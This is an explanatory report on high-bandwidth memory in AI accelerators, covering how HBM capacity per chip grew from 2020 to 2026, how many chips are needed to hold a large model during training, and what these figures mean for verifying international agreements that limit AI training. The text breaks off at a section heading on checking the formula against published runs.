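# High-bandwidth memory, the minimum number of chips for training a frontier AI model, and the verification of AI agreements

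## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why does it affect the size of a training cluster?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built as small stacks of thin memory dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry). Each stack sits right beside a processor and connects to it through a thousand or more short wires. Nearly every chip that companies use to train large AI models has several of these stacks.

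The amount of HBM on a chip affects how many chips a developer needs to train a large model. Large models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers spread them over many, and they need fewer chips if each one has more memory. This matters for proposals to limit AI training by international agreement, because inspectors would have to verify that nobody is training a large model in secret, and smaller clusters are easier to hide.

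### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator is a processor package for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, and "chip" in this field usually means the whole package. It contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several HBM stacks beside them. Different factories make the dies and the stacks, which are then mounted together in a step called advanced packaging. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of HBM itself to China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains that this was possible because HBM exists as a separate product before it is joined to a processor.

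According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a current HBM stack has 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the same basic kind of working memory that laptops and servers use, on top of a base die that connects the stack to the processor. Vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals between the layers, but they take up room. SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of its ordinary DDR4 memory and only 0.16 into its HBM3.

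In exchange the processor gets a much wider path to its data. The number of bytes that a memory delivers per second is the number of data lines times the speed of each line, divided by eight, since a byte is eight bits. SK hynix (2014) compared HBM's 1,024 data lines with the 64 of DDR3, a standard server memory of the time. The multiplication gives the last column here:

| Memory | Data lines | Gigabits per second, per line | Gigabytes per second |
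|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 module | 64 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| First-generation HBM stack | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM3 stack | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM4 stack (2025 standard) | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |

The first HBM delivered ten times as much data per second as DDR3, even though each of its data lines was slower. Ordinary server memory has sped up since then, but so has HBM, and HBM still has more data lines.

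The memory also has to sit close to the logic die because the connection between them is so wide. A circuit board cannot hold wires as densely as HBM needs, so, as Patel and colleagues describe, manufacturers place the logic dies and the memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring. Shorter wires save time and energy, so the stacks belong directly against the edge of the logic die. Only two of its four edges are free for them, because the other two carry the connections that leave the package. Since space along those edges is limited, manufacturers add memory by making the stacks taller.

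### Capacity and bandwidth

A memory stack's capacity is the number of bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can deliver to the processor. According to SK hynix, an HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes a second, equivalent to about 163 full-HD films of 5 gigabytes each. The larger version of that stack holds 24 gigabytes, far less than a home hard disk, but it can deliver its entire contents about 34 times a second.

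AI Frontiers compares HBM to a factory's stockroom and conveyor belt combined. The conveyor belt represents bandwidth, or how fast the memory can supply data. Logic dies spend much of their time waiting for data, and low bandwidth can lengthen a training run. The stockroom represents capacity, or how much data the memory can hold. The less capacity each chip has, the more chips a developer needs just to hold a model.

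### From a games card to the data centre

Processor speeds had been rising much faster than the rate at which memory could supply data, a mismatch that computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. AI Frontiers traces the idea of HBM to AMD, an American processor company that began working on it in the mid-2000s. SK hynix says it started its HBM work in 2009 and launched the first product in 2013, but that the market was not quite ready.

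High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was first sold to video game players, in AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X graphics card in 2015. The card had four stacks, each with four DRAM dies on a base die. Each stack held 1 gigabyte, giving the card 4 gigabytes of memory, with a total bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second, CDRInfo reported at the time. Nvidia announced the Tesla P100, a data-centre chip with HBM, in April 2016. As AI models grew over the following years, HBM became almost essential for a serious AI chip. The standards body JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, which doubles the number of data lines, according to its release on Business Wire.

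Patel and colleagues write that all leading accelerators for training and running generative AI use HBM. Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *High Bandwidth Memory*, a primer from the research institute RAND, write that most leading chips do. The difference might matter to an inspector, since a count of HBM would miss any capable chip that doesn't use it.

### What happens in a training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. Each step starts with a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model's layers, from first to last, and predict each next token. They store the intermediate results, called activations, for use in the backward pass. In the backward pass, the chips compare the predictions with the real text and work from the last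 layer to the first, calculating a gradient for every weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A procedure called the optimiser then adjusts each weight to reduce the error, using the gradient and running averages from earlier steps. The chips keep the weights and the optimiser's averages for the next batch but discard the activations.

Training a model takes far more memory than storing the finished model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) gives a minimum of 16 bytes per parameter for a common set-up. The weights used in the forward pass take up 2 of those bytes, and the other 14 hold gradients, a more precise copy of the weights, and the optimiser's values. Activations need additional memory beyond the 16 bytes.

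The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) illustrates how models outgrow a single chip's memory. Its smallest model had 2 billion parameters, which take up 32 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and the developers could train it without splitting it. At 7 billion parameters (112 gigabytes), they ran out of memory and had to split the model. The largest had 40 billion parameters (640 gigabytes), and they divided each copy across eight chips. Today's leading models are many times larger. Keren Bergman, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, told Scientific American, for *The AI boom has a memory problem*, that the memory close to a processor is "one or two orders of magnitude less than what you need". Taken literally, that means it takes between ten and a hundred chips just to hold the model.

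Developers have several ways of cutting, and they usually combine them:

- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of a single layer among chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own run of consecutive layers.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks ("experts"). Different chips hold different experts.

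These methods add overhead because the chips must constantly exchange results and, in a pipeline, some sit idle until others finish. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes this as a tax on the memory saved.

Data parallelism is a different matter, because in its plain form it saves no memory at all. Every group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. After the backward pass the groups add up their gradients, as *Accelerating Compound LLM Training Workloads with Maestro* (2026) explains, so that all the copies change in the same way. The purpose is speed. (In a newer variant the groups also divide the training state among themselves, and each chip fetches the missing pieces when it needs them. *DynaTrain* (2026) counts this as usual in modern training software.)

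The Salamandra team trained its 40-billion-parameter model on 512 to 2,048 chips. Each copy of the model occupied only eight chips, so the team ran 64 to 256 copies in parallel. The size of a training cluster therefore depends on both the memory needed to hold the model and the computing speed needed to finish training in a reasonable time. More HBM per chip reduces the number of chips needed for memory, but does much less to reduce the number needed for speed.

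### What a limit on training would require

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations. No agreement limiting AI training exists, but there are drafts. The most explicit is probably the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who concede that the political will for it is lacking. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took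 about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so some developers had already exceeded the proposed limit.

Inspectors can look for chips, but they can't tell how many FLOP have gone into a model by looking at a building. The draft therefore also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites (an H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100). Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

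An inspectorate would then have two jobs, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It would have to check that the declared chips do what their owners claim, and that there are no undeclared ones, whether in a hidden data centre or scattered over many places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the second job into tracking newly made chips from the factory and finding old ones already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for old chips to fail first as the forbidden cluster gets smaller.

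*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties in verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that states have managed in nuclear arms control. But that paper, the work of Baker and Kulp's group, and the draft agreement all focus especially on AI development that relies on thousands of highly specialised chips. If a few dozen chips could do the same work, much of their reasoning would need to be re-examined.

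### Why small clusters are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an outsider could observe at sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Electricity records also become less useful at smaller sizes, because a constant load of 100 kilowatts does not stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

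The 10,000 threshold is uncertain because it rests on one open-source study, in which a classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may well do better. But their estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An owner could also split one training run among several small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for buildings.

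More HBM per package reduces the number of packages needed to hold a model, but it may not make a cluster proportionally easier to hide. This analysis measures cluster size in computing speed, and the physical signs of a cluster come from its electricity use and heat. A new chip with several times the memory of an old one generally also computes faster and uses more power, so a cluster with a tenth of the packages may be more than a tenth as visible. If a state used very few chips, training might also take years.

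One question is how far the growth of HBM per chip since 2020 has lowered the number of chips needed to train a large model, and when computing speed sets that number instead. Another is whether HBM would be a good thing for inspectors to count. Freed and colleagues find that only three companies make it at a globally competitive scale, and each stack is a separate object before it goes into an accelerator. Counting stacks might therefore be easier than counting logic dies, provided the stacks can be tracked after they leave the factory.

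## How much memory does each accelerator carry, and is it still growing?

Nvidia's leading AI chip carried 40 or 80 gigabytes of HBM in 2020, depending on the version, and carries 288 in 2026. Most of that increase came between 2022 and 2025. The newest chip, Rubin, has no more memory than the chip before it, and the next one may have less.

### Accelerators from 2020 to 2026

The table below follows Nvidia's main data-centre chips, because Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to still be by far the largest user of HBM in 2027. The A100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet and the Rubin figures from its product page. Patel and colleagues give the figures for the H100 and for Blackwell, the 2024 generation. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) gives the capacity of Blackwell Ultra, an upgrade with more memory. The last row is the newest chip from AMD, Nvidia's main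 rival, as described in TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

| Chip | Year | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Logic dies | GB per logic die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, first version | 2020 | 40 | 1.6 | 1 | 40 |
| A100, second version | 2020 | 80 | 2.0 | 1 | 80 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | about 3 | 1 | 80 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 192 | 8 | 2 | 96 |
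| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 288 | 8 | 2 | 144 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 19.2 | 2 | 144 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 432 | 23.3 | several smaller ones | not comparable |

The H100 had faster memory than the second A100 but the same capacity. Capacity then rose by a factor of 2.4 with Blackwell and a further 1.5 with Blackwell Ultra. Rubin more than doubled the bandwidth but kept the same capacity. Rubin is already on sale, and its first production shipments brought Nvidia nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

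Chips with the same name can carry different amounts of memory. Nvidia also sells these generations on boards of eight chips, and each chip on those boards has less memory. In June 2026 Nvidia listed 1.4 terabytes for eight B200s (about 175 gigabytes per chip), 2.1 terabytes for eight B300s (about 260 gigabytes per chip), and 2.3 terabytes for eight Rubins. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has since lowered the Rubin figure to 2 terabytes, or about 250 gigabytes per chip, so on these boards the newest generation has slightly less memory than the one before it. TechRadar suggests that Nvidia is either using smaller stacks or switching off one stack in eight, but Nvidia has not explained the change.

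### Stacks, dies and gigabits

An accelerator's capacity in gigabytes is the number of stacks in the package, times the DRAM dies in each stack, times the gigabits on each die, divided by eight. Rubin has eight stacks, according to Tom's Hardware, and each stack has 12 dies of 24 gigabits:

8 stacks × 12 dies × 24 gigabits = 2,304 gigabits = 288 gigabytes

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB* lists 5,120 data lines for both versions of the A100. Each memory stack of that generation had 1,024 lines, so both versions had five working stacks. The next table compares them with later chips, including Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia announced in 2025 for release in 2027.

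| Chip | Stacks | GB per stack | Capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, first version | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| A100, second version | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Rubin | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 36 | 432 |
| Rubin Ultra, as planned in 2025 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

Memory per accelerator grew 3.6-fold between the second A100 and Rubin, because the number of stacks grew by a factor of 1.6 and the capacity of each stack by a factor of 2.25.

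Adding a stack increases both capacity and bandwidth because each stack has its own data lines, while adding a die to an existing stack increases only capacity. AMD's twelve stacks reach 23.3 terabytes a second with each line running at about 7.6 gigabits a second, below the 8 in the HBM4 standard. Nvidia's eight stacks need about 9.4 gigabits a second per line to reach 19.2 terabytes a second. AMD could therefore use memory that is easier to make, but it needs a package with room for four more stacks.

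Makers cannot keep adding dies to a stack, because it has to be the same height as the logic die beside it. Patel and colleagues explain that JEDEC raised the standard's height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer. Sixteen dies fit within the new limit. Twenty would require thinner dies or smaller gaps between them, and makers may stop at 16.

Each extra die also adds a bonding step that can ruin the stack. If every bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-die stacks survive, 89% of 12-die stacks and 85% of 16-die stacks. Real losses are probably higher, because small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack can add up in a tall one.

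### The yearly growth rate

The average growth rate depends heavily on which chips are chosen as the start and end points. These are the rates over the six years from 2020 to 2026:

| Start and end | Capacity, growth per year | Bandwidth, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First A100 to Rubin | 39% | 52% |
| Second A100 to Rubin | 24% | 45% |
| First A100 to MI455X | 49% | 57% |
| Second A100 to MI455X | 32% | 50% |
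| Second A100 to Rubin, per logic die | 10% | 29% |

Nvidia doubled the A100's memory within the year, so the second version is a better starting point for measuring growth. From there, memory per package grew 24% a year across Nvidia's own chips, or 32% if the end point is the MI455X. At those rates, it doubles roughly every two and a half to three and a quarter years.

Bandwidth grew faster than capacity whichever chips are compared. The growth rate depends partly on Nvidia's bandwidth figure for Rubin, which has changed several times, according to TechRadar. The target was 13 terabytes a second in early 2025 and 22 by January 2026, when SK hynix and Samsung were reportedly struggling to make memory that fast. Nvidia lowered the published figure to 19.2 in September 2026. Growth from the second A100 is 45% a year using 19.2, and would have been 49% using 22.

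None of these averages is a reliable forecast, because growth has been uneven. Nvidia's capacity per package did not change for two years, grew 3.6-fold over the next three, and then stopped growing again. Another year of growth at 24% would give a chip with about 360 gigabytes in 2027. Nvidia planned nearly three times that amount, but the samples it has reportedly tested have considerably less.

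### More than one logic die per package

About half of the growth in Nvidia's memory capacity per chip comes from counting a package with two logic dies as one chip. The A100 and H100 each have one large logic die, while Blackwell and Rubin packages have two that work together as one processor. Wccftech describes Rubin's dies as reticle-sized, meaning each is about as large as a chip factory can print in one exposure. Since Nvidia cannot make the dies much larger, it puts more of them in each package.

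Memory per package rose from 80 to 288 gigabytes between the second version of the A100 and Rubin, but memory per logic die rose only from 80 to 144 gigabytes, a factor of 1.8 in six years.

The memory per package determines how many packages a developer has to buy to hold a given model. But an agreement that allowed each party a fixed number of packages would become looser whenever manufacturers put more dies in each one. This is a reason to set the limit in H100-equivalents, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does.

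Nvidia markets a rack of 72 Rubin chips as a single supercomputer, so buyers may soon treat the rack as the unit they buy. Each rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM.

### Rubin Ultra may have less memory than Rubin

Under the 2025 plan, Rubin Ultra would have four logic dies, 16 stacks and about 1 terabyte of HBM. Nvidia has since considered much less. *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), published on 4 August by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, reported that Nvidia had not yet chosen between stacks of 8 and 12 dies, or between HBM4 and a faster successor called HBM4E. On 8 August, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (Kwon, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia had tested at least three samples, some with 192 gigabytes and some with 256, compared with 288 for Rubin.

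Shorter stacks alone cannot explain a drop from 1 terabyte to 192 gigabytes. The table below gives the capacity of each option with eight stacks and with sixteen, assuming 24 gigabits per HBM4 die, as in Rubin, and 32 gigabits per HBM4E die.

| Type of stack | With 8 stacks (GB) | With 16 stacks (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 dies of HBM4 | 192 | 384 |
| 8 dies of HBM4E | 256 | 512 |
| 12 dies of HBM4 | 288 | 576 |
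| 12 dies of HBM4E | 384 | 768 |

Both reported samples match the eight-stack column exactly. So does the 384 gigabytes that a Nvidia processor could contain by 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from a Washington research centre. Nvidia may have switched to a package half the size of the one it announced, or the reported figures may describe only half of a package. The second possibility remains open because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die chip in November. (The original 1 terabyte does not fit the table at all. With these dies it would take stacks of 16, while TrendForce says that Nvidia's baseline design had 12.)

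Capacity per logic die does not depend on which package is used if each die keeps four stacks, as in Rubin and the 2025 plan. The samples would then have 96 and 128 gigabytes per logic die, compared with 144 for Rubin and 256 in the plan. The 96-gigabyte sample would return to the level of the 2024 B200.

Reports since August have been mixed. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, reported on 27 August that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply a larger share of 8-die stacks for Rubin itself (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). On 8 September it reported that Rubin Ultra was moving from 12-die stacks to 8-die stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). By 18 October, however, DigiTimes expected most Rubin products to keep their 12-die stacks, according to a Russian news item, *Nvidia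 всё же не будет экономить* (2026).

Nvidia still lists 288 gigabytes for Rubin in its 72-chip rack, and by late November it did not appear to have announced a final figure for Rubin Ultra. TrendForce expected tests of the new memory in the second half of 2026 to settle the matter (*Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens*, 2026). A cut is plausible, perhaps likely, but the only evidence for it is analysts' notes and press reports.

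Other companies are considering similar changes. Kwon (2026), in *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나*, reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors the company could adjust the memory on its chips for tasks where adding more brings little saving. TrendForce says several cloud companies are evaluating lower HBM capacities for the AI chips they design themselves.

### Shortage, testing and price

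HBM is made of DRAM, so it competes for factory capacity with the DRAM used in laptops, phones and servers. TrendForce expects DRAM to remain scarce through 2027. It projects that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50 to 60% that year and still fall short of demand. New factories take years to build. CSIS notes that Micron, the only American maker, does not expect to open its two new plants in Idaho before 2027, and that Intel's chief executive expects no relief until 2028.

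Technical uncertainty adds to the shortage. 12-die HBM4E stacks have not yet passed Nvidia's tests, and TrendForce says it is unclear how quickly manufacturers can produce them with few enough defects. Nvidia is also testing samples with shorter stacks or older memory, which would give it something to ship if the 12-die version is late.

Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the components of their chips. Memory's share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%. The four companies' total spending on components rose by about $30 billion from 2024 to 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

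The size of the increase is uncertain. If only the cost of memory is in doubt, Epoch AI's ranges are 48 to 56% for the earlier quarter and 60 to 67% for the later one. The ranges widen enough to overlap if every component's cost is at an extreme of its range.

Those estimates stop at the end of 2025, and prices have risen since. According to the Russian report, TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise by a further 121% in 2027. Such a rise would give chip designers a reason to use less of it. If memory is 63% of the component cost, the components of an otherwise unchanged chip would cost roughly 76% more. Replacing 12-die stacks with 8-die stacks would cut that new total by about a quarter, assuming that the price of a stack is proportional to its capacity.

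Memory per chip can fall while the total supply of HBM stays the same. TrendForce points out that, within one generation, using more dies per stack gives each accelerator more memory but reduces the number of accelerators that Nvidia can ship. For example, 960 good DRAM dies would be enough for ten accelerators with eight 12-die stacks each (96 dies per accelerator), or fifteen with eight 8-die stacks each (64 dies per accelerator).

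Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, writes that reducing the memory per accelerator could make AI developers reconsider how many chips they need for large models. For example, a model that just fits in the memory of ten accelerators with 12-die stacks would need fifteen with 8-die stacks.

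## How many chips does it take to hold a model during training?

Holding a model of 1 trillion parameters during training takes at least 200 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of HBM each, or at least 56 with 288 gigabytes. Both numbers are the parameter count times 16 bytes, divided by the memory of one chip. Real training runs use more chips because activations also take up memory and most developers train several copies of a model at once.

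This section uses the example of a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. That is about the size of Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025.

### What the 16 bytes hold

The 16-byte figure comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. It applies to training with the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, in which the chips do most of their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) but update the weights in 32 bits (4 bytes each).

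| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | The forward and backward passes calculate with it |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | It measures how the error changes with the weight |
| Weight, 32-bit | 4 | The optimiser updates this more precise copy |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | It sets the direction of the update |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | It scales the size of the update |

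Chips calculate faster in 16 bits, but the updates are too small for 16-bit weights. Suppose a weight is 1 and an update should add 0.0002. The common FP16 format has no number between 1 and about 1.001, so the result rounds back to 1, however many times the update is repeated. In 32 bits, the next number after 1 is about 1.0000001, so small changes add up. After each update, the chips round the 32-bit weights to make a new 16-bit copy, as *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes.

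Adam needs the two running averages for its update rule. For a weight w with gradient g, it calculates:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m and v are the averages, β₁ and β₂ (both slightly below 1) set how slowly they change, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects the averages slightly in the first steps. Averaging the gradient smooths out differences between batches. Dividing by √v gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients are usually large.

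GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so at 16 bytes per parameter its training state takes up 24 gigabytes. According to *ZeRO*, standard software could not train it on a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the remaining 8 gigabytes were evidently too few for everything else that training needs to hold in memory.

Other set-ups need somewhat more or less than 16 bytes. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, count 20, because they include a 32-bit copy of the gradient. The AI company Applied Compute lists values that add up to 14 bytes for its further training of Kimi K3, Kimi K2's much larger successor, since it keeps Adam's averages in 16 bits. Going from 14 to 20 bytes raises the minimum for the example from 175 to 250 chips with 80 gigabytes. (Kimi K2 itself used Muon, an optimiser that keeps one average per weight instead of two.)

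### From bytes to chips

The memory minimum is the total memory that training needs, divided by the memory available on each chip:

chips = (bytes per parameter × parameters + activations) / (HBM per chip × usable share)

The result must be rounded up to a whole number of chips. The usable share is the fraction of HBM that software can fill in practice. Temporary buffers take up some of the rest, and fragmentation wastes some by leaving free memory scattered in gaps too small to use. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) treats a training plan as safe only if its predicted memory use is no more than 80% of a chip's memory.

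The example model has a training state of 16 terabytes. The table gives the minimum number of chips if that state could fill all of the HBM, and if it could fill only 70%, leaving the rest for activations, buffers and gaps. The 70% figure is a fairly generous assumption.

| HBM per chip (GB) | Chips with this much | Minimum, state fills all HBM | Minimum, state fills 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | First A100 | 400 | 572 |
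| 80 | Second A100, H100 | 200 | 286 |
| 141 | H200 (an H100 with more memory) | 114 | 163 |
| 192 | B200 | 84 | 120 |
| 288 | B300, Rubin | 56 | 80 |

The minimum number of chips is inversely proportional to the memory per chip, so the 3.6-fold growth in memory from the second A100 to Rubin cuts it by a factor of 3.6. If Nvidia gives Rubin Ultra 192 gigabytes, as in one of the samples it has reportedly tested, the minimum goes back up from 56 to 84.

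The same formula gives the largest model that a given set of chips can hold during training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Together, those chips have 1.28 terabytes of HBM, enough for the training state of an 80-billion-parameter model if the training state could use all of it. Sixteen H200s have the same peak computing speed, so they would also count as 16 H100-equivalents, but they could hold a 141-billion-parameter model on the same assumption. A limit on computing speed therefore doesn't determine how large a model the permitted chips can hold.

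### Sparse models need room for every parameter

*Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi team's technical report, describes a model in which most layers have 384 experts and send each token through eight of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The training state of the 32 billion parameters active for each token would take up only half a terabyte, which fits on seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

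A mixture-of-experts model sends different tokens to different experts. Kimi K2's training batches contained 67 million tokens, so the average expert received about 1.4 million tokens per batch. Each training step therefore uses every expert's weights, gradients and optimiser values. This makes the size of the training state depend on the total number of parameters, even though the number of active parameters determines most of the arithmetic.

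Developers accept the larger memory requirement because extra experts make training more efficient. In smaller experiments, the Kimi team kept the number of active parameters the same and added experts. A model with eight experts for each active one needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same error as a model with 48. Someone short of memory could instead use fewer experts and more computation.

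More HBM has made a model of fixed size much easier to hold, but leading open-weight models have also grown quickly enough to cancel much of that gain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, with 104 billion active, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models. At 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters would take at least 208 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Kimi K3 would take at least 234 chips with 192 gigabytes each, or 156 with 288.

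### Memory for activations

The training state has the same size whatever text the model is training on. Activations depend on how much text the chips process at once. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive a formula for one layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

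Here, s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences the chips process together, h is the number of values that represent each token, and a is the number of attention heads. Attention is the part of a layer that compares each token with others in the sequence, and each head makes its own set of comparisons.

The 34 is the total number of bytes for the results that grow in proportion to the length of the text: 11 from the attention block, 19 from the block that follows it, and 4 from two steps that keep the values in a steady range. The other term covers the comparisons between pairs of tokens, so it grows with the square of the sequence length.

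GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has 96 heads and represents each token with 12,288 values. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives:

2,048 × 1 × 12,288 × (34 + 80) = 2.87 billion bytes, or 2.87 gigabytes per layer

GPT-3's 96 layers produce about 275 gigabytes of activations, a tenth of its 2.8-terabyte training state. The next table shows how the activation memory for one layer grows.

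| Tokens per sequence | One sequence (GB per layer) | Two sequences (GB per layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 4,096 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| 8,192 | 35.6 | 71.3 |

Developers limit this growth by processing a batch a few sequences at a time and adding up the gradients. They also usually recompute the attention results instead of storing them, which leaves only the memory that grows in proportion to sequence length. The exact numbers apply to models like GPT-3, but a mixture-of-experts model stores different results.

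Splitting the model doesn't always spread the activations evenly. Tensor parallelism, with a refinement that Korthikanti and colleagues introduce, divides them among the chips that share a layer. Pipeline parallelism doesn't reduce the activation memory needed in the first stage. To keep a pipeline of 64 stages busy, developers need about 64 small batches under way at once, and the first stage has to keep activations for all of them until the backward pass reaches it. Storing activations for 64 times as many batches cancels the saving from having only a sixty-fourth of the layers. The chips in that stage run out of memory first, so their capacity determines the minimum number of chips for the whole cluster.

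This explains the size of one of the team's tests, which ran a single copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, in 64 stages of eight chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state took up 31 gigabytes per chip. According to the team's formula, activations would have needed another 82 gigabytes on each first-stage chip, or 29 if the attention results were recomputed. With recomputation, the total is 60 gigabytes, which fits on an A100. With half as many chips, each first-stage chip would have needed about 91 gigabytes, which does not fit. The team therefore used more than two and a half times the bare minimum of 200 chips.

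### Several copies of the same model

With plain data parallelism, four copies of the example would take up 64 terabytes.

Sharding, the newer variant in which the copies divide the training state among themselves, removes the duplicates. Each chip deletes the weights that it fetches from others as soon as it has used them. Developers can share out the whole training state in this way or only some of it. Here is what each choice would mean for four copies of the example, before activations:

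| What the copies share out | Total memory (TB) | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 800 | 223 |
| 32-bit weights and Adam's averages | 28 | 350 | 98 |
| 32-bit weights, Adam's averages and gradients | 22 | 275 | 77 |
| The whole training state | 16 | 200 | 56 |

*Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) quotes the largest models that 64 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, could train with the three kinds of sharding: 7.6, 14.4 and 128 billion parameters. Without sharding, a 32-gigabyte V100 can hold the training state for only 2 billion parameters. The quoted figures are exactly what 16 bytes per parameter would allow if the memory were completely full, so they are probably calculated limits. A real run would also need memory for activations.

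Full sharding saves the most memory but makes the chips exchange more data, so many developers use only partial sharding. The Kimi team sharded only the optimiser values. DeepSeek's engineers used the Muon optimiser, which needs a whole table of weights at once to calculate an update, so they could not split the tables freely. For the parts of the model outside the experts, their solution wastes up to about 10% of the memory involved and keeps duplicates in very large clusters.

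The size of a known training cluster is a poor guide to the smallest possible one, because someone hiding a training run could keep a single copy of the model and accept slower training.

### Checking the formula against published runs

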